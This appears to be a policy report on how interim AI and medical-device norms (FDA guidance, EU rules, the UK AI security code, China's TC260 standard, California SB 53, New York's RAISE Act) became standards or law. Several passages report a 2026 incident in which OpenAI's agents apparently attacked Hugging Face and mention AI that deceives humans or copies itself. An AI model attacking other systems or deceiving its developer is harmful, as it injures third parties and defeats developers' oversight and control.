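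The 22 submissions show that reviewers using the guidance could get makers to provide documents that no statute mentioned, because the makers were waiting for a decision. The submissions can't show how often FDA refused a device over security, because the auditors chose only devices that had passed review.

FDA still wanted firmer powers. RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals, reported in 2018 that the agency was already considering whether to seek authority to require a list of software components. In 2021 Suzanne Schwartz, who led the responsible FDA office, asked Congress for that authority. No statute then expressly required makers to address cybersecurity, before or after sale, according to MedTech Dive. 24x7, a trade magazine, reported that FDA also wanted makers to build devices that could be patched and to adopt procedures for disclosing flaws.

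Congress agreed in December 2022, and section 524B of the device law took effect on 29 March 2023. The U.S. Code's *Ensuring cybersecurity of devices* contains the text, which fits on less than a page. It applies to a "cyber device", meaning one that contains software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. The applicant must:

- submit a plan to find and fix vulnerabilities after sale, including a procedure for disclosing them;
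- maintain processes that give "reasonable assurance" that the device is secure, and release patches;
- provide a list of the device's software components;
- meet any further requirements that FDA sets by regulation.

"Reasonable assurance" is about as vague as the "adequate" protection in Article 55 of the AI Act. FDA can define the term by regulation but doesn't have to, and so far it has relied on guidance. The final guidance, issued in September 2023, ran to 57 pages. FDA revised it in June 2025 and again on 3 February 2026, when it aligned the guidance with the new quality management rule. RAPS reports that FDA made the 2026 revision under Level 2 procedures, without taking public comment first.

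Jessica Wilkerson, a cyber policy adviser at FDA, said the law's main items "had already been included in our guidance" (Al-Faruque, 2023, *FDA premarket cybersecurity guidance clarifies SBOM requirements*). Congress seems to have copied these items from FDA, which had spent eight years finding out what device makers could produce.

### The list of software components

Modern medical devices contain software from many suppliers, and a flaw in one shared component can affect many products. FDA gives the example of URGENT/11, a set of flaws in a common third-party component that raised safety concerns across several medical specialties. A hospital can quickly find out which of its machines are affected only if someone has listed their software components. That list is called a software bill of materials (SBOM).

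| Date | Step | What makers were to provide | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2014 | Final guidance | Nothing detailed on component lists | No |
| October 2018 | Draft guidance | A list of software and hardware components | No |
| April 2022 | Second draft | A list of software components | No |
| March 2023 | Section 524B | A list of commercial, open-source and off-the-shelf software | Yes, for cyber devices |
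| September 2023 | Final guidance | A machine-readable list, with the support status and end-of-support date of each component | Only as far as section 524B goes |

Hardware was dropped from the list after device makers objected that including it was too burdensome, Al-Faruque reports. The makers had an obvious commercial motive, but they may also have been right, and the change left a requirement that FDA could enforce.

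On 1 October 2023, six months after the law took effect, FDA began refusing submissions that did not meet section 524B, according to Blue Goat Cyber, a company that sells security services to device makers. The company also quotes a typical letter in which FDA tells the applicant that the list of software components is missing and that section 524B(b)(3) requires it. Before 2023, a reviewer could have asked for the list but could not have cited a statutory requirement for it.

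The law requires the list, and the guidance still describes what a good one contains. In slides for engineers, *FDA’s Medical Device Cybersecurity Program and SBOM*, Wilkerson writes that the new authority requires the list and that FDA "also wants" information on known vulnerabilities and on when support ends. In 2025 FDA was building software to check submitted lists for completeness against criteria from a US government-led working group, and to search them for known flaws (HHS's *CDRH Software Bill of Materials Completeness and Vulnerability Scanner* (2025)). The criteria come from the non-binding guidance, but a maker whose list fails an automated check will have trouble treating them as optional.

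Industry was not fully ready for this. Speakers at a 2025 conference said that the tools for assembling component lists were still at an early stage and that FDA was understanding about it (Al-Faruque, 2025, *Experts offer tips on assembling SBOMs for medical devices*).

The duty also has gaps. It applies only when a maker submits an application, so it doesn't cover a scanner that a hospital bought years ago and will use for another ten unless the maker submits a change. GAO warns that such legacy devices can be more vulnerable than others and put the rest of the hospital's network at risk. The definition also excludes devices that cannot connect to the internet and devices still in clinical trials. FDA Law Blog's *It's the Law Now* (2023) expected FDA's recommendations for devices in trials to remain nonbinding.

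### Did submissions get better?

*Cybersecurity Features of Digital Medical Devices* (Stern, Gordon and colleagues, 2019) has the only count that spans several years, based on FDA's public summaries of devices authorised from 2002 to 2016. Of the products that contained software, 2.13% had a summary that mentioned cybersecurity. The share averaged 1.4% in the first decade and 5.5% in 2015 and 2016.

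The share of public summaries that mentioned security roughly quadrupled after the 2014 guidance. The guidance may have caused the increase, but hospitals and hackers were also paying more attention to device security in those years. Public summaries are also much shorter than the applications behind them, so they can omit security work. The inspector general's reviewers found security documents in applications from 2016, when about 95% of summaries for software devices still didn't mention security.

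Nobody seems to have published a matching count for the years since section 524B. FDA must have the data, since it receives every application, and a yearly count of applications with a complete component list would show whether turning the recommendation into a requirement changed anything. For now, the only evidence is the inspector general's 22 files and the inference that applications for cyber devices very probably include a list, because FDA can now refuse those that don't. None of this shows whether hospitals suffer fewer successful attacks as a result.

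### Approving changes in advance

Approval before sale suits a product that stays the same, but makers of AI software want to retrain it as new data arrives. Ordinarily, a significant change needs a new submission. In April 2019, FDA proposed in a discussion paper a way to avoid these new submissions. The maker would describe in its original application which changes it expected to make and how it would test them, and FDA would approve the plan along with the device.

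Congress adopted the idea in the same December 2022 act that contained section 524B. A maker who follows an approved "predetermined change control plan" need not return to FDA for each change. A plan contains a description of the changes, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. FDA issued draft guidance on these plans in April 2023, finalized it in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025.

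For example, the maker of a hypothetical program that looks for strokes in brain scans could plan to retrain it on images from new brands of scanner. The maker would promise to release an update only if, on a fixed set of test scans, the program still finds at least as many strokes as before with no more false alarms. FDA would review that plan once. If the maker later wanted the program to read scans of children, it would have to apply again because the plan doesn't cover that use.

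This approach suits software that does one task and has a right answer doctors can check. The FDA had authorised more than 1,300 AI-enabled devices by the end of 2025, up from the 900 that the head of its device centre reported to a House subcommittee in 2024. Most are narrow tools, such as programs that read medical images, so requiring approval has evidently not kept AI off the market. Still, the FDA complained in written testimony for that hearing that existing pathways don't give makers enough flexibility, according to Healthcare IT News' *House Health Subcommittee grills FDA leaders over med device missteps*.

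An earlier experiment, which FDA began in 2017, went less well. It tested certifying software companies on the quality of their development process so that their products could get a lighter review. The agency concluded in 2022 that such a scheme needed new legal authority, according to Medtech Insight's *Software Pre-Certification Program Highlights Needs For Legislative Change, FDA Says*. FDA could use guidance to shape what went into an application, but not to replace the review that the statute required.

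General principles for machine learning spread more widely but carry less weight. In October 2021 FDA and its British and Canadian counterparts published ten, including that developers should keep training data separate from test data and monitor a model after release. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a voluntary group of regulators from around the world, adopted a version in January 2025. A reviewer could check a submission against the principle on test data, but most of the others are closer to reminders. FDA published more detailed draft recommendations on managing AI software throughout its life in 2025.

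### Europe's device rules arrived before their standards

The EU's Medical Device Regulation began to apply on 26 May 2021, a year late because of the pandemic. By then the Commission had not cited any harmonised standards for it in the Official Journal. CEN and CENELEC had turned down the Commission's first request for standards in 2020 and accepted a second only weeks before the regulation began to apply. The Commission cited the first five standards, mostly for sterilisation, in July 2021. The second request covers more than 200 standards, and by 2025 the Commission had cited only a few dozen.

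Device makers in Europe carried on because many of the missing standards already existed as international texts, or as European ones that the Commission had cited under the older directives. Makers could use these texts as evidence of good practice but got no presumption of conformity from them.

The Medical Device Coordination Group, a body of experts from the member states, wrote guidance to fill the rest and has now issued well over a hundred documents. The guidance does not bind makers, but makers of all but the lowest-risk devices need a certificate from a notified body, an independent organisation that member states authorise to assess products. The Regulation requires notified bodies to take guidance into consideration, so their assessors will ask makers about it. The law therefore gives EU guidance some of the weight that FDA guidance has.

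*Cybersecurity requirements for medical devices in the EU and US*, a 2025 comparison, found FDA's treatment of component lists and third-party software more detailed and better expressed than that in the group's 2019 cybersecurity guidance.

Common specifications, which the Commission can write itself, played a small part. A 2020 set covers hospitals that clean and reuse single-use devices, and a 2022 set covers products without a medical purpose, such as coloured contact lenses and wrinkle fillers. Makers must follow these specifications unless they can justify a solution that is at least equivalent. The two sets filled gaps that no standards committee was about to fill, and the Commission did not try to write the 200 missing standards this way.

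### Why the transition took so long

The worst shortage was of assessors. The Regulation required a stricter assessment of every device with an old certificate, and the old certificates were to lapse by May 2024. By October 2022 notified bodies had received about 8,100 applications and issued about 2,000 certificates. Around 17,000 old certificates were due to expire in the first five months of 2024 alone.

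Hospitals risked losing devices they were using safely. In March 2023 Parliament and Council extended the deadlines to the end of 2027 for higher-risk devices and the end of 2028 for the rest, provided the maker applied to a notified body by May 2024 and did not significantly change the design. They cited the notified bodies' limited capacity and the danger of shortages. Missing standards probably slowed each assessment, since maker and assessor had to agree case by case on what counted as good enough, but a full set of standards would not have increased the number of assessors.

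The EU postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties in a similar way, though late standards were much more central to that delay. In both cases lawmakers set a date before anyone knew whether the people and documents needed to meet it would exist. In December 2025 the Commission proposed simplifying the medical device rules.

### Frontier models need no clearance

FDA's guidance worked because a device maker who ignored it had to persuade a reviewer some other way before selling the device. Frontier AI developers mostly face no such reviewer. In the EU, they can put a model on the market and answer the AI Office's questions later, and leaving out a document that the EU code recommends does not delay the release. In the United States, the government gets early access to models through a formally voluntary arrangement.

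An approval requirement for frontier models would change that, but Europe's experience with devices is a reason to design one carefully. A regulator who had to approve models today would have no formal standard for dangerous capabilities and, like the Pentagon with its certificates, too few assessors. If the rule forced reviewers to hurry, their approvals might mean little. FDA was in a better position when it wrote its cybersecurity guidance, because it had been reviewing devices for decades and its staff could add security to a review they already knew how to do.

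Some of FDA's methods would work without a full approval regime. The AI Office could keep a public list of test methods that it accepts, as FDA does with standards, and add a new method within weeks when researchers find a better one. Providers would gain some certainty without waiting for standards from CEN and CENELEC. The Office would need staff able to judge the methods, and providers would lobby for tests their models already pass.

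The component list is a good model for choosing what to make compulsory first. It has a known format, a reviewer can see whether it is there, and makers had several years of drafts to object and prepare. Incident reports and records of who can access a model's parameters have the same qualities, but criteria for acceptable risk do not. FDA's example offers little help with such criteria, since after more than a decade the agency still judges "reasonable assurance" of security case by case.

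Change plans, which name the permitted changes in advance, are the most tempting idea to borrow because frontier developers update their models constantly. The EU code exempts models similar to earlier ones from outside testing and lets the company judge the similarity, whereas the FDA agrees to the limits beforehand and the maker must return to the agency for any change beyond them. But a stroke detector has one job, and its maker can list the ways it might fail. A developer who retrains a general-purpose model may not know what new abilities will appear, so a change plan would have to rely on someone other than the developer testing the model after each change.

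## How do interim AI norms become formal standards and law?

Some interim AI norms have become formal standards or law, most of them faster than the rules for cameras and medical devices did. Britain's 2025 code on AI security became a European standard in ten months. China turned a committee document into a national standard in fourteen months. California required developers to publish and follow safety frameworks about two years after Anthropic wrote the first one. The drafters saved time by copying existing text, usually including its gaps.

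### A standards body adopts a code

The British government planned from the start for its AI security code to become a standard. It published a draft in May 2024 in *A call for views on the cyber security of AI*, where it also announced that it would submit the final text to ETSI. The draft already used "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations, as standards bodies do, so ETSI had less to rewrite.

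The UK government's *Government response on AI cyber security* (2025) explains that it chose ETSI because industry has a key role there, its standards are free and its process is usually fast. Some of the 123 respondents wanted the requirements to be compulsory, but the government declined, citing the 80% who supported its plan.

The government published the final code on 31 January 2025. ETSI issued it as a technical specification, TS 104 223, in April. A specification needs only an ETSI committee's approval, whereas a European standard also goes to the national standards bodies for comment and a vote. Those bodies had from 8 September to 8 December to respond, and ETSI adopted the standard, EN 304 223, on the last day. They then had until 30 September 2026 to withdraw any conflicting standards of their own.

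ETSI turned the final code into a European standard in half the time it had taken for consumer devices, partly because the arguments had already taken place during the government's consultation. Counted from the first public draft, the process took almost 19 months.

The most instructive clause is a small one about staff training. The table compares it with three others:

| Subject | Draft, May 2024 | Code, January 2025 | EN 304 223, December 2025 |
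|---|---|---|---|
| Review of training material on AI security | At least every six months | "Regularly" | "Regularly" |
| Red teaming | Recommended | Absent from the testing rules | Absent from the testing rules |
| Ability to restore a system after an attack | Required | Recommended | Recommended |
| Releasing hashes, which let others check that a model is genuine | No such rule | Required | Required |

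An inspector could have checked the six-month limit by comparing two dates, whereas "regularly" could mean every month or every three years. The government removed all such time limits so that the code would not be "overly prescriptive". It also wrote that a majority of respondents had found the draft's level of detail sufficient, although by its own figures 45% had, 32% had not and the rest didn't know.

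The government had better reasons for dropping red teaming. Some respondents found the testing rules too prescriptive, and there was no agreed international framework for red teaming. But the second reason became circular when the code was used as the basis for an international standard, which leaves out red teaming because the code did.

The government also improved the text after the consultation, adding a thirteenth principle on disposing of data and models and replacing a vague instruction to know where assets are with a duty to keep an inventory. Another new provision states that developers "shall put proportionate protections in place" for confidential model weights. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) keeps that sentence, so the requirement became no more precise by going through a standards body. It is no more specific than the AI Act, which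 requires "adequate" cybersecurity, and less specific than the EU code of practice, which names an encryption strength.

EN 304 223 also has little legal weight so far. A company that follows it gets no presumption of conformity with the EU AI Act. ETSI's *A world first* (2026) says the standard's new status brings "alignment with European legislation, including the EU AI Act", but Estonia's national catalogue lists no directive or regulation beside the standard, ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025). The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, not ETSI, for the Act's cybersecurity standard. They are writing a separate one, which iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* says gives objective criteria for deciding whether a security measure is adequate. A company can still show EN 304 223 to customers and insurers, but an outside assessor needs an agreed way to test against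 it, and techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* (2026) reported in January that ETSI was still developing one.

The UK government had promised to update its *AI cyber security code of practice* (2025) to match the standard, but as of May 2026 the code recorded no change since the day it was published.

### A state committee's document becomes a national standard

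China began with a regulation, the Interim Measures on generative AI, which took effect in August 2023. It requires providers whose services could sway public opinion to file with the authorities. The Measures did not specify how to test a model, so the national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, wrote a technical document that did. It issued a draft in October 2023 and the final text, TC260-003, on 29 February 2024.

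SAC/TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) uses far more numerical thresholds than the British code. Before collecting training data from a source, a provider must sample it and reject the source if more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", a category that includes political content the Chinese state censors. The provider must also test the model's answers against 31 listed risks. In the manual test, the provider draws at least 1,000 questions from a question bank, and at least 900 of the answers must be free of all 31 risks.

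TC260-003 was not a formal standard, but providers were to assess themselves against it and submit the report with their filings. Like a medical device maker facing FDA guidance, a provider could in theory have taken another approach, but would then have had to convince the official handling its filing.

TC260 released a draft national standard in May 2024. The final version, GB/T 45654, came out on 25 April 2025 and took effect on 1 November. The "T" marks it as recommended, so it is still legally voluntary and gets its force from the filing system it supports.

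| | TC260-003 (2024) | GB/T 45654 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on illegal content in a data source | 5% | 5% |
| Share of answers that must be free of listed risks | 90% | 90% |
| Test methods | A chapter of requirements | An appendix "for reference" |
| Use of users' input for training | Records of consent required | Records of consent recommended |
| Time for the people who label data | Must be adequate | No such rule |
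| General provisions, with a warning on long-term risks | A chapter near the front | No such chapter |

The numbers did not change, and the pass rate moved into the main rules on model safety. The test methods now fill about 25 pages, but because they are in a reference appendix, providers can more easily use other methods. The rules on users' data were loosened only slightly, but the change affects a great many people.

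The last row matters most for frontier AI. TC260-003 told providers to pay close attention to AI that might deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself, and to the use of AI to make malware or biological or chemical weapons. This general instruction had little legal value because it came with no test, but it was unusual in a document mainly about content. The introduction to the Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025) mentions only "new cybersecurity risks and challenges" and the need for a safety baseline. One plausible explanation is that standards drafters keep what an assessor can measure. If so, turning a text into a formal standard will tend to remove its warnings about dangers that nobody can yet test for.

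Baidu, Alibaba, Huawei and DeepSeek helped draft China's national standard, alongside universities and state institutes. Editors at CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, doubted in their English edition, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), that the authorities could enforce the stricter measures, given the "cutthroat competition" among Chinese developers.

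### A legislature copies a promise

California and New York made frontier safety frameworks, which developers had published voluntarily, a legal requirement. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and its strictest requirements apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million.

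These large developers must publish a framework that explains how they set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, reduce the risks, protect unreleased weights and use outside assessors. They must review it at least once a year and follow it. A developer that breaks its own framework therefore now breaks the law, and so does one that makes a materially false statement about its compliance. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation. For a company that only just meets the revenue limit, that is:

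$1 million ÷ $500 million = 0.2% of turnover

The EU's maximum for the same company would be 3%, fifteen times as much.

SB 53 adopts only the disclosure part of the promise developers made at Seoul. It omits the other part, a commitment not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. Each company still chooses its own thresholds and may change them if it publishes the new framework and its reasons within 30 days. In February 2026, a month after the law took effect, Anthropic dropped its unconditional commitment to pause training, a change SB 53 does not forbid.

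In other respects the law goes further than the promises. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. They must also regularly send the Office summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. The EU's AI Act may not cover internal use, because it exempts research and testing.

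But the definition of an incident is narrow. Loss of control over a model counts if it causes death or injury. The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face caused no reported deaths or injuries, so it would probably qualify only if the model had deceived its developer outside a test in a way that increased the risk of catastrophe.

New York's legislature passed a stronger bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It would have banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 only after legislators agreed to amend it along the lines of SB 53. The amended Act applies from 1 January 2027. It drops the ban and cuts the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million, but it gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident and sets up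 an oversight office in the state's financial regulator.

The governor argued that New York should match California because developers would otherwise face a patchwork of state rules. That is a reasonable concern, and two large states with nearly the same law come close to a national rule. But to match California, New York gave up its ban, the only provision in either text that set out when a developer must not release a model.

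The federal government has tried several times to override state laws on AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so the task force has to win its cases. In October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill by Anthropic that would override some state laws. Anthropic conceded that the wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026). SB 53 stays in force unless Congress overrides it or a court blocks it.

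California's Office of Emergency Services may accept a federal law, regulation or guidance document on incident reporting in place of the state's own reporting requirement, provided that it is at least roughly as strict. A developer that chooses to follow the federal document and then fails to would break California law, so even non-binding federal guidance could become binding on that developer under state law.

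### A statute rewards the use of guidance

Some states leave guidance voluntary but give a legal advantage to companies that follow it. Ohio did this for cybersecurity in 2018. A business sued there for negligence after a data breach can defend itself by showing that its security programme reasonably conformed to a recognised framework, such as NIST's Cybersecurity Framework or SP 800-171.

Texas has applied the idea to AI. Its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since 1 January 2026, bans a short list of intentional misuses, such as building a system to encourage people to harm themselves. A company can avoid liability if it finds its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with NIST's profile for generative AI or another recognised framework. NIST published the profile in July 2024 as a companion to its AI Risk Management Framework. Colorado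 wrote a similar defence into its AI Act of 2024, but lawmakers postponed it before it took effect.

The Texan version gives companies a sensible incentive, because they get the benefit only if they look for their own mistakes. Its weakness is the word "complies". NIST's AI framework sorts risk management into four functions (govern, map, measure and manage) and, like the Cybersecurity Framework, has no pass mark. Suppose one company tests its chatbot for harmful advice once, before launch, and writes up the result, while another runs the test every week. Both have measured a risk, so both could claim to comply, and a Texas judge would have to decide how much testing is substantial without guidance from NIST. Lawyers will probably end up comparing paperwork, and large companies have more of it.

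The reference to the "most recent version" causes a different problem, because anything a federal administration removes from the profile also drops out of the Texas defence without a vote by the state legislature. In July 2025 the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change and diversity from its AI framework. The FDA avoided this problem by writing one dated edition of ISO 13485 into its regulations, but that text will go out of date. Ohio found a decent compromise for cybersecurity by giving businesses a year to catch up with each new edition, though outside bodies still decide what the editions contain.

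### Government pressure without a statute

In June 2026 President Trump issued an executive order calling for a "voluntary framework" under which the US government would get access to leading AI models up to 30 days before their release. The order expressly disclaims any licensing requirement. Congress has not passed a law requiring developers to submit their models.

On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which Anthropic restored on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October 2026 article in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, argues that these actions have created a licensing system in practice.

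The argument depends on what a developer expects to happen if it refuses a review. No American developer formally needs a licence to sell a model. But every developer saw the Commerce Department take two models off the market, and export controls carry criminal penalties. A company about to release a model worth billions would be reckless to turn down a "voluntary" review by the same government. The order and the export rules are separate instruments, but that matters little because the government can fall back on the export rules if a developer refuses.

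"Licensing" may not be the right word. The government has used export controls against a developer's released models in only one known case, which ended within three weeks. OpenAI may have had its own reasons to go slowly. This system also lacks the published criteria, decision deadline and appeal process of a real licensing system. The FDA has all three, plus a regulation that bars its staff from presenting guidance as law.

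Those missing features are a reason for more concern, though. On the three tests for interim instruments, the American arrangement has a strong backstop, but outsiders can't judge how specific it is or how the government applies it. In early November The Information reported, in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, that officials would not disclose its contents. A developer can't know in advance what would make a model unacceptable, and the public can't tell whether officials are treating competitors alike. Others also can't build on an arrangement they can't read, whereas ETSI could adopt the British code because it was public.

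### Codes as evidence of reasonable care

A code can also acquire legal force in a lawsuit. In a negligence case, an American court asks whether the defendant took reasonable care, and juries may hear evidence of industry codes and standards on that point. Breaking a code is evidence of carelessness, but not proof. Following common practice isn't a full defence either. In the classic case, *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held a tug owner liable after two tugs without working radios missed a storm warning and lost their barges. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court reasoned that a whole industry may be slow to adopt an obvious precaution.

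The 2026 suit over the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents could lead a court to apply this doctrine to frontier AI. A plaintiff claiming negligence could cite soft law such as the EU code, which OpenAI signed and which commits it to assess the risk of losing control of a model. EN 304 223, which ETSI adopted seven months before OpenAI disclosed the breach, requires developers to build and tune models in dedicated environments kept separate by technical controls, and to limit an AI system's permissions on other systems to what it needs. The plaintiff could argue that a careful developer would have done these things whether or not it had promised to.

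OpenAI would have serious counterarguments. The ETSI standard is about protecting AI systems from attackers, but in this case the AI system was the attacker. The EU code was written for a European statute and lets each company set its own criteria for acceptable risk. Neither text specifies how strong a test environment must be, so even a jury that accepted them as evidence of the standard of care would need expert witnesses to explain how strong this one should have been. The emails about ignored staff warnings would probably influence a jury more than any code. A judgment on the standard of care is likely to be years away, and the parties may settle first.

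If courts do start to treat codes this way, companies may respond by signing fewer of them or by insisting on vaguer wording. The risk is real, but refusing to sign offers less protection than it seems to. A court can consult a code as a record of good practice even if the defendant never signed it, as with the tugs that lacked radios. And SB 53 now obliges the largest developers to publish their frameworks, which gives plaintiffs the company's own account of what it considers careful. (SB 53 itself doesn't let them sue, since only the Attorney General can enforce it.)

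European courts will have less room to use codes in this way under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which treats software as a product and covers products sold from 9 December 2026. A court must presume that a product is defective if the claimant shows that it breaches mandatory safety requirements. Breaking a voluntary code doesn't trigger this presumption, though a judge could still take it into account. The Directive also compensates only individuals, which would rule out a claim by a company like Hugging Face.

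### Early wording tends to stay

Later drafters treat interim texts as settled, even though the texts are meant to be provisional. Changing a clause reopens the argument behind it, which every organization that takes over a text has a reason to avoid.

Some passages of EN 304 223 changed little from the British text. The reason given for including end-users as a group is still that "the voluntary Code" places expectations on developers, although the document is now a European standard. The standard also defines "affected entities" as people and technologies that are "not directly affected" by AI systems, where the British drafters presumably meant "indirectly affected". They added this definition after the consultation, and it was not corrected by the ETSI committee or in the enquiry by national standards bodies.

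These slips are harmless, but they suggest that reviewers did not read every line afresh, possibly including more important ones. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), the April 2025 specification, listed 21 outside documents as "necessary" for applying it. One was the 2023 beta version of OpenAI's safety framework, and others came from Google, Amazon and Nvidia. For eight months, an industry-wide specification formally depended on one company's internal policy. ETSI corrected this in the European standard, which lists all 21 as merely informative, but the standard still cites the 2023 beta, which OpenAI replaced in April 2025.

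The most consequential interim rule to survive into law may be the threshold in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which required reports on models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. The order's drafters needed a quick way to separate the largest future models from existing ones, and computation was easy to count. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, but California and New York adopted the same figure, so a provisional threshold now determines which developers have legal duties. If developers find ways to build dangerous models with less computation, the laws will not cover those models.

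Stable wording lets companies plan, and copying a text that people have already tried is safer than inventing one. The risk of keeping old wording is greatest for numbers and test methods, which go out of date, and for omissions, which are hard to notice in a text that everyone now treats as complete. As a partial remedy, California's technology department must recommend each year from 2027 whether to update the law's definitions, including that of a frontier model. Legislators would still have to make any changes.

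### How long each route took

| Case | First text | Harder text | Months | Lost on the way | Fixed or added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI security code | January 2025 | EN 304 223, December 2025 | 10 | Nothing major after the final code, which had dropped time limits and red teaming | 13 principles as a European standard |
| TC260-003 | February 2024 | GB/T 45654, April 2025 | 14 | Chapter with the warning on long-term risks | 5% and 90% thresholds |
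| Safety frameworks (California) | September 2023 | SB 53, in force January 2026 | 27 | Promise to hold back dangerous models | Duty to publish and follow a framework |
| Safety frameworks (New York) | September 2023 | RAISE Act, in force January 2027 | 39 | The bill's own ban on unreasonably risky releases | 72-hour incident reports |
| NIST generative AI profile | July 2024 | Texas defence, January 2026 | 17 | Nothing, but still no pass mark | Protection from liability |
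| US pre-release access | June 2026 | Export controls, June 2026 | Under 1 | Published criteria, if there were any | Power to force a withdrawal |
| Consumer devices | October 2018 | British law, April 2024 | 66 | Duties to fix flaws and supply updates | Three checkable duties |
| Medical device cybersecurity | October 2014 | Section 524B, March 2023 | 101 | Hardware in component lists | Security plan, patches, software list |

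The numbers of months are not quite comparable, because the texts in the third column differ in legal force. EN 304 223 is not binding, and the Texan profile protects companies but doesn't require them to do anything. The fairest comparison is between the two British codes. The device code took 20 months to become a European standard, and the AI security code took 10. The device code became law almost four years after it became a standard, but the government has announced no plan to make the AI security code law. In January 2025 it repeated its promise of binding rules for the few companies that build the most powerful models, but that would be a separate law.

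## Does interim soft law delay binding rules?

Interim soft law may delay binding rules, but nobody has shown that a code or pledge held up any particular AI law. The best evidence that it could comes from experiments in which people asked for less regulation once an industry had promised to restrain itself. The EU's experience suggests the opposite. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models, which had an interim code, started on time, while the duties for high-risk systems, which had none, were postponed by a year or more.

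### A bridge to law or a substitute for it

Supporters of soft law compare it with having no rules, because they doubt that a statute would arrive in time. Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, argues in *"Soft Law" Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that soft law will have to fill the gap in AI governance, at least in the short term. In *Soft Law for Hard Problems* (2018), Ryan Hagemann, Jennifer Huddleston Skees and Adam Thierer argued more broadly that soft law was becoming the main way the United States governed new technologies, since Congress and formal rulemaking couldn't keep up.

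An agency can publish guidance without a vote in the legislature and correct it a year later. A pledge can cover companies in several countries at once, as the Seoul commitments did for developers from the United States, France, South Korea, China and the United Arab Emirates. Regulators also learn from soft law what companies can realistically do, as the FDA did before Congress required lists of software components.

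Some soft law carries penalties. In Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem*, Marchant gives the example of stem cell research. The top journals in that field expect authors to show that they followed agreed standards, which gives scientists who want to publish a strong reason to comply.

Critics reply that a code can weaken the push for binding rules. People who hear that the leading companies have signed a safety pledge may assume that someone is handling the problem. Yet Wang and colleagues found that the average signatory of the 2023 White House commitments had published evidence of keeping only about half of them. A scandal holds legislators' attention for a few months, and a pledge made during that time can keep them from acting before their attention moves on. Companies can also withdraw a pledge, as Anthropic did with its unconditional promise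 to pause training. If a legislature had shelved a bill because of that promise, the public would have been left with neither the promise nor a law.

### Using soft law against hard law

Both sides of this debate treat soft law as either a substitute for hard law or a step towards it. Shaffer and Pollack (2010), in *Hard vs. Soft Law*, add that governments and companies use soft law to undermine binding rules they dislike. They point out that legal texts don't act by themselves, so it is more useful to ask who is promoting a text and why.

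Their main example is the dispute between the United States and the EU over genetically modified food. Each side promoted its position in the international bodies that suited it best, including the Codex Alimentarius Commission, which writes voluntary food standards. After a 1995 trade agreement gave those standards weight in trade disputes, countries had more at stake in negotiating them and bargained harder. The commission lost some of the informality that had made it useful, and the binding trade rules became less predictable as rival norms multiplied.

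The EU's code of practice has had some of the same trouble. Companies and the American government lobbied over its wording because following it counts as evidence of compliance with a statute. They probably wouldn't have lobbied that way over a statement of principles with no legal effect.

Shaffer and Pollack expect hard and soft law to support each other when the powerful parties broadly agree, and to clash when those parties disagree about who should bear the costs. Parties without enough support to pass a binding rule tend to settle for a soft one. The theory is about states, but it is a reasonable guide to AI, where developers and legislators often disagree about costs.

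### How much self-regulation is enough to stop a law?

*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) explains the critics' worry with an economic model. Firms first choose how much to restrain themselves. The public then decides whether to spend the money, time and political attention needed to campaign for a law. If it does, the political process sets the rules. Firms that expect this will restrain themselves just enough that a campaign isn't worthwhile.

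Suppose a law would give the public protection worth 100, and getting it passed would cost 30. (The numbers are invented.) Voluntary measures reduce what the law would add:

| Protection firms offer voluntarily | What a law would add | Cost of the campaign | Does the public campaign? | Public's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 30 | Yes | 100 − 30 = 70 |
| 50 | 50 | 30 | Yes | 100 − 30 = 70 |
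| 71 | 29 | 30 | No | 71 |

The firms offer 71 and avoid the law. The public gets 29 less protection than the law would have provided, but it saves the 30 that campaigning would have cost, so it ends up slightly better off. The firms also gain if complying with the law would have cost them more than their offer. Maxwell and colleagues find conditions under which heading off a law benefits everyone, once the costs of politics are counted, so a delay in legislation is not always a loss.

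The result changes if the campaign might fail. Suppose it has only a 40% chance of success. With no voluntary measures, campaigning is still worthwhile, since 40% of 100 is more than 30. But if the firms offer 26:

40% × (100 − 26) = 29.6, which is less than 30

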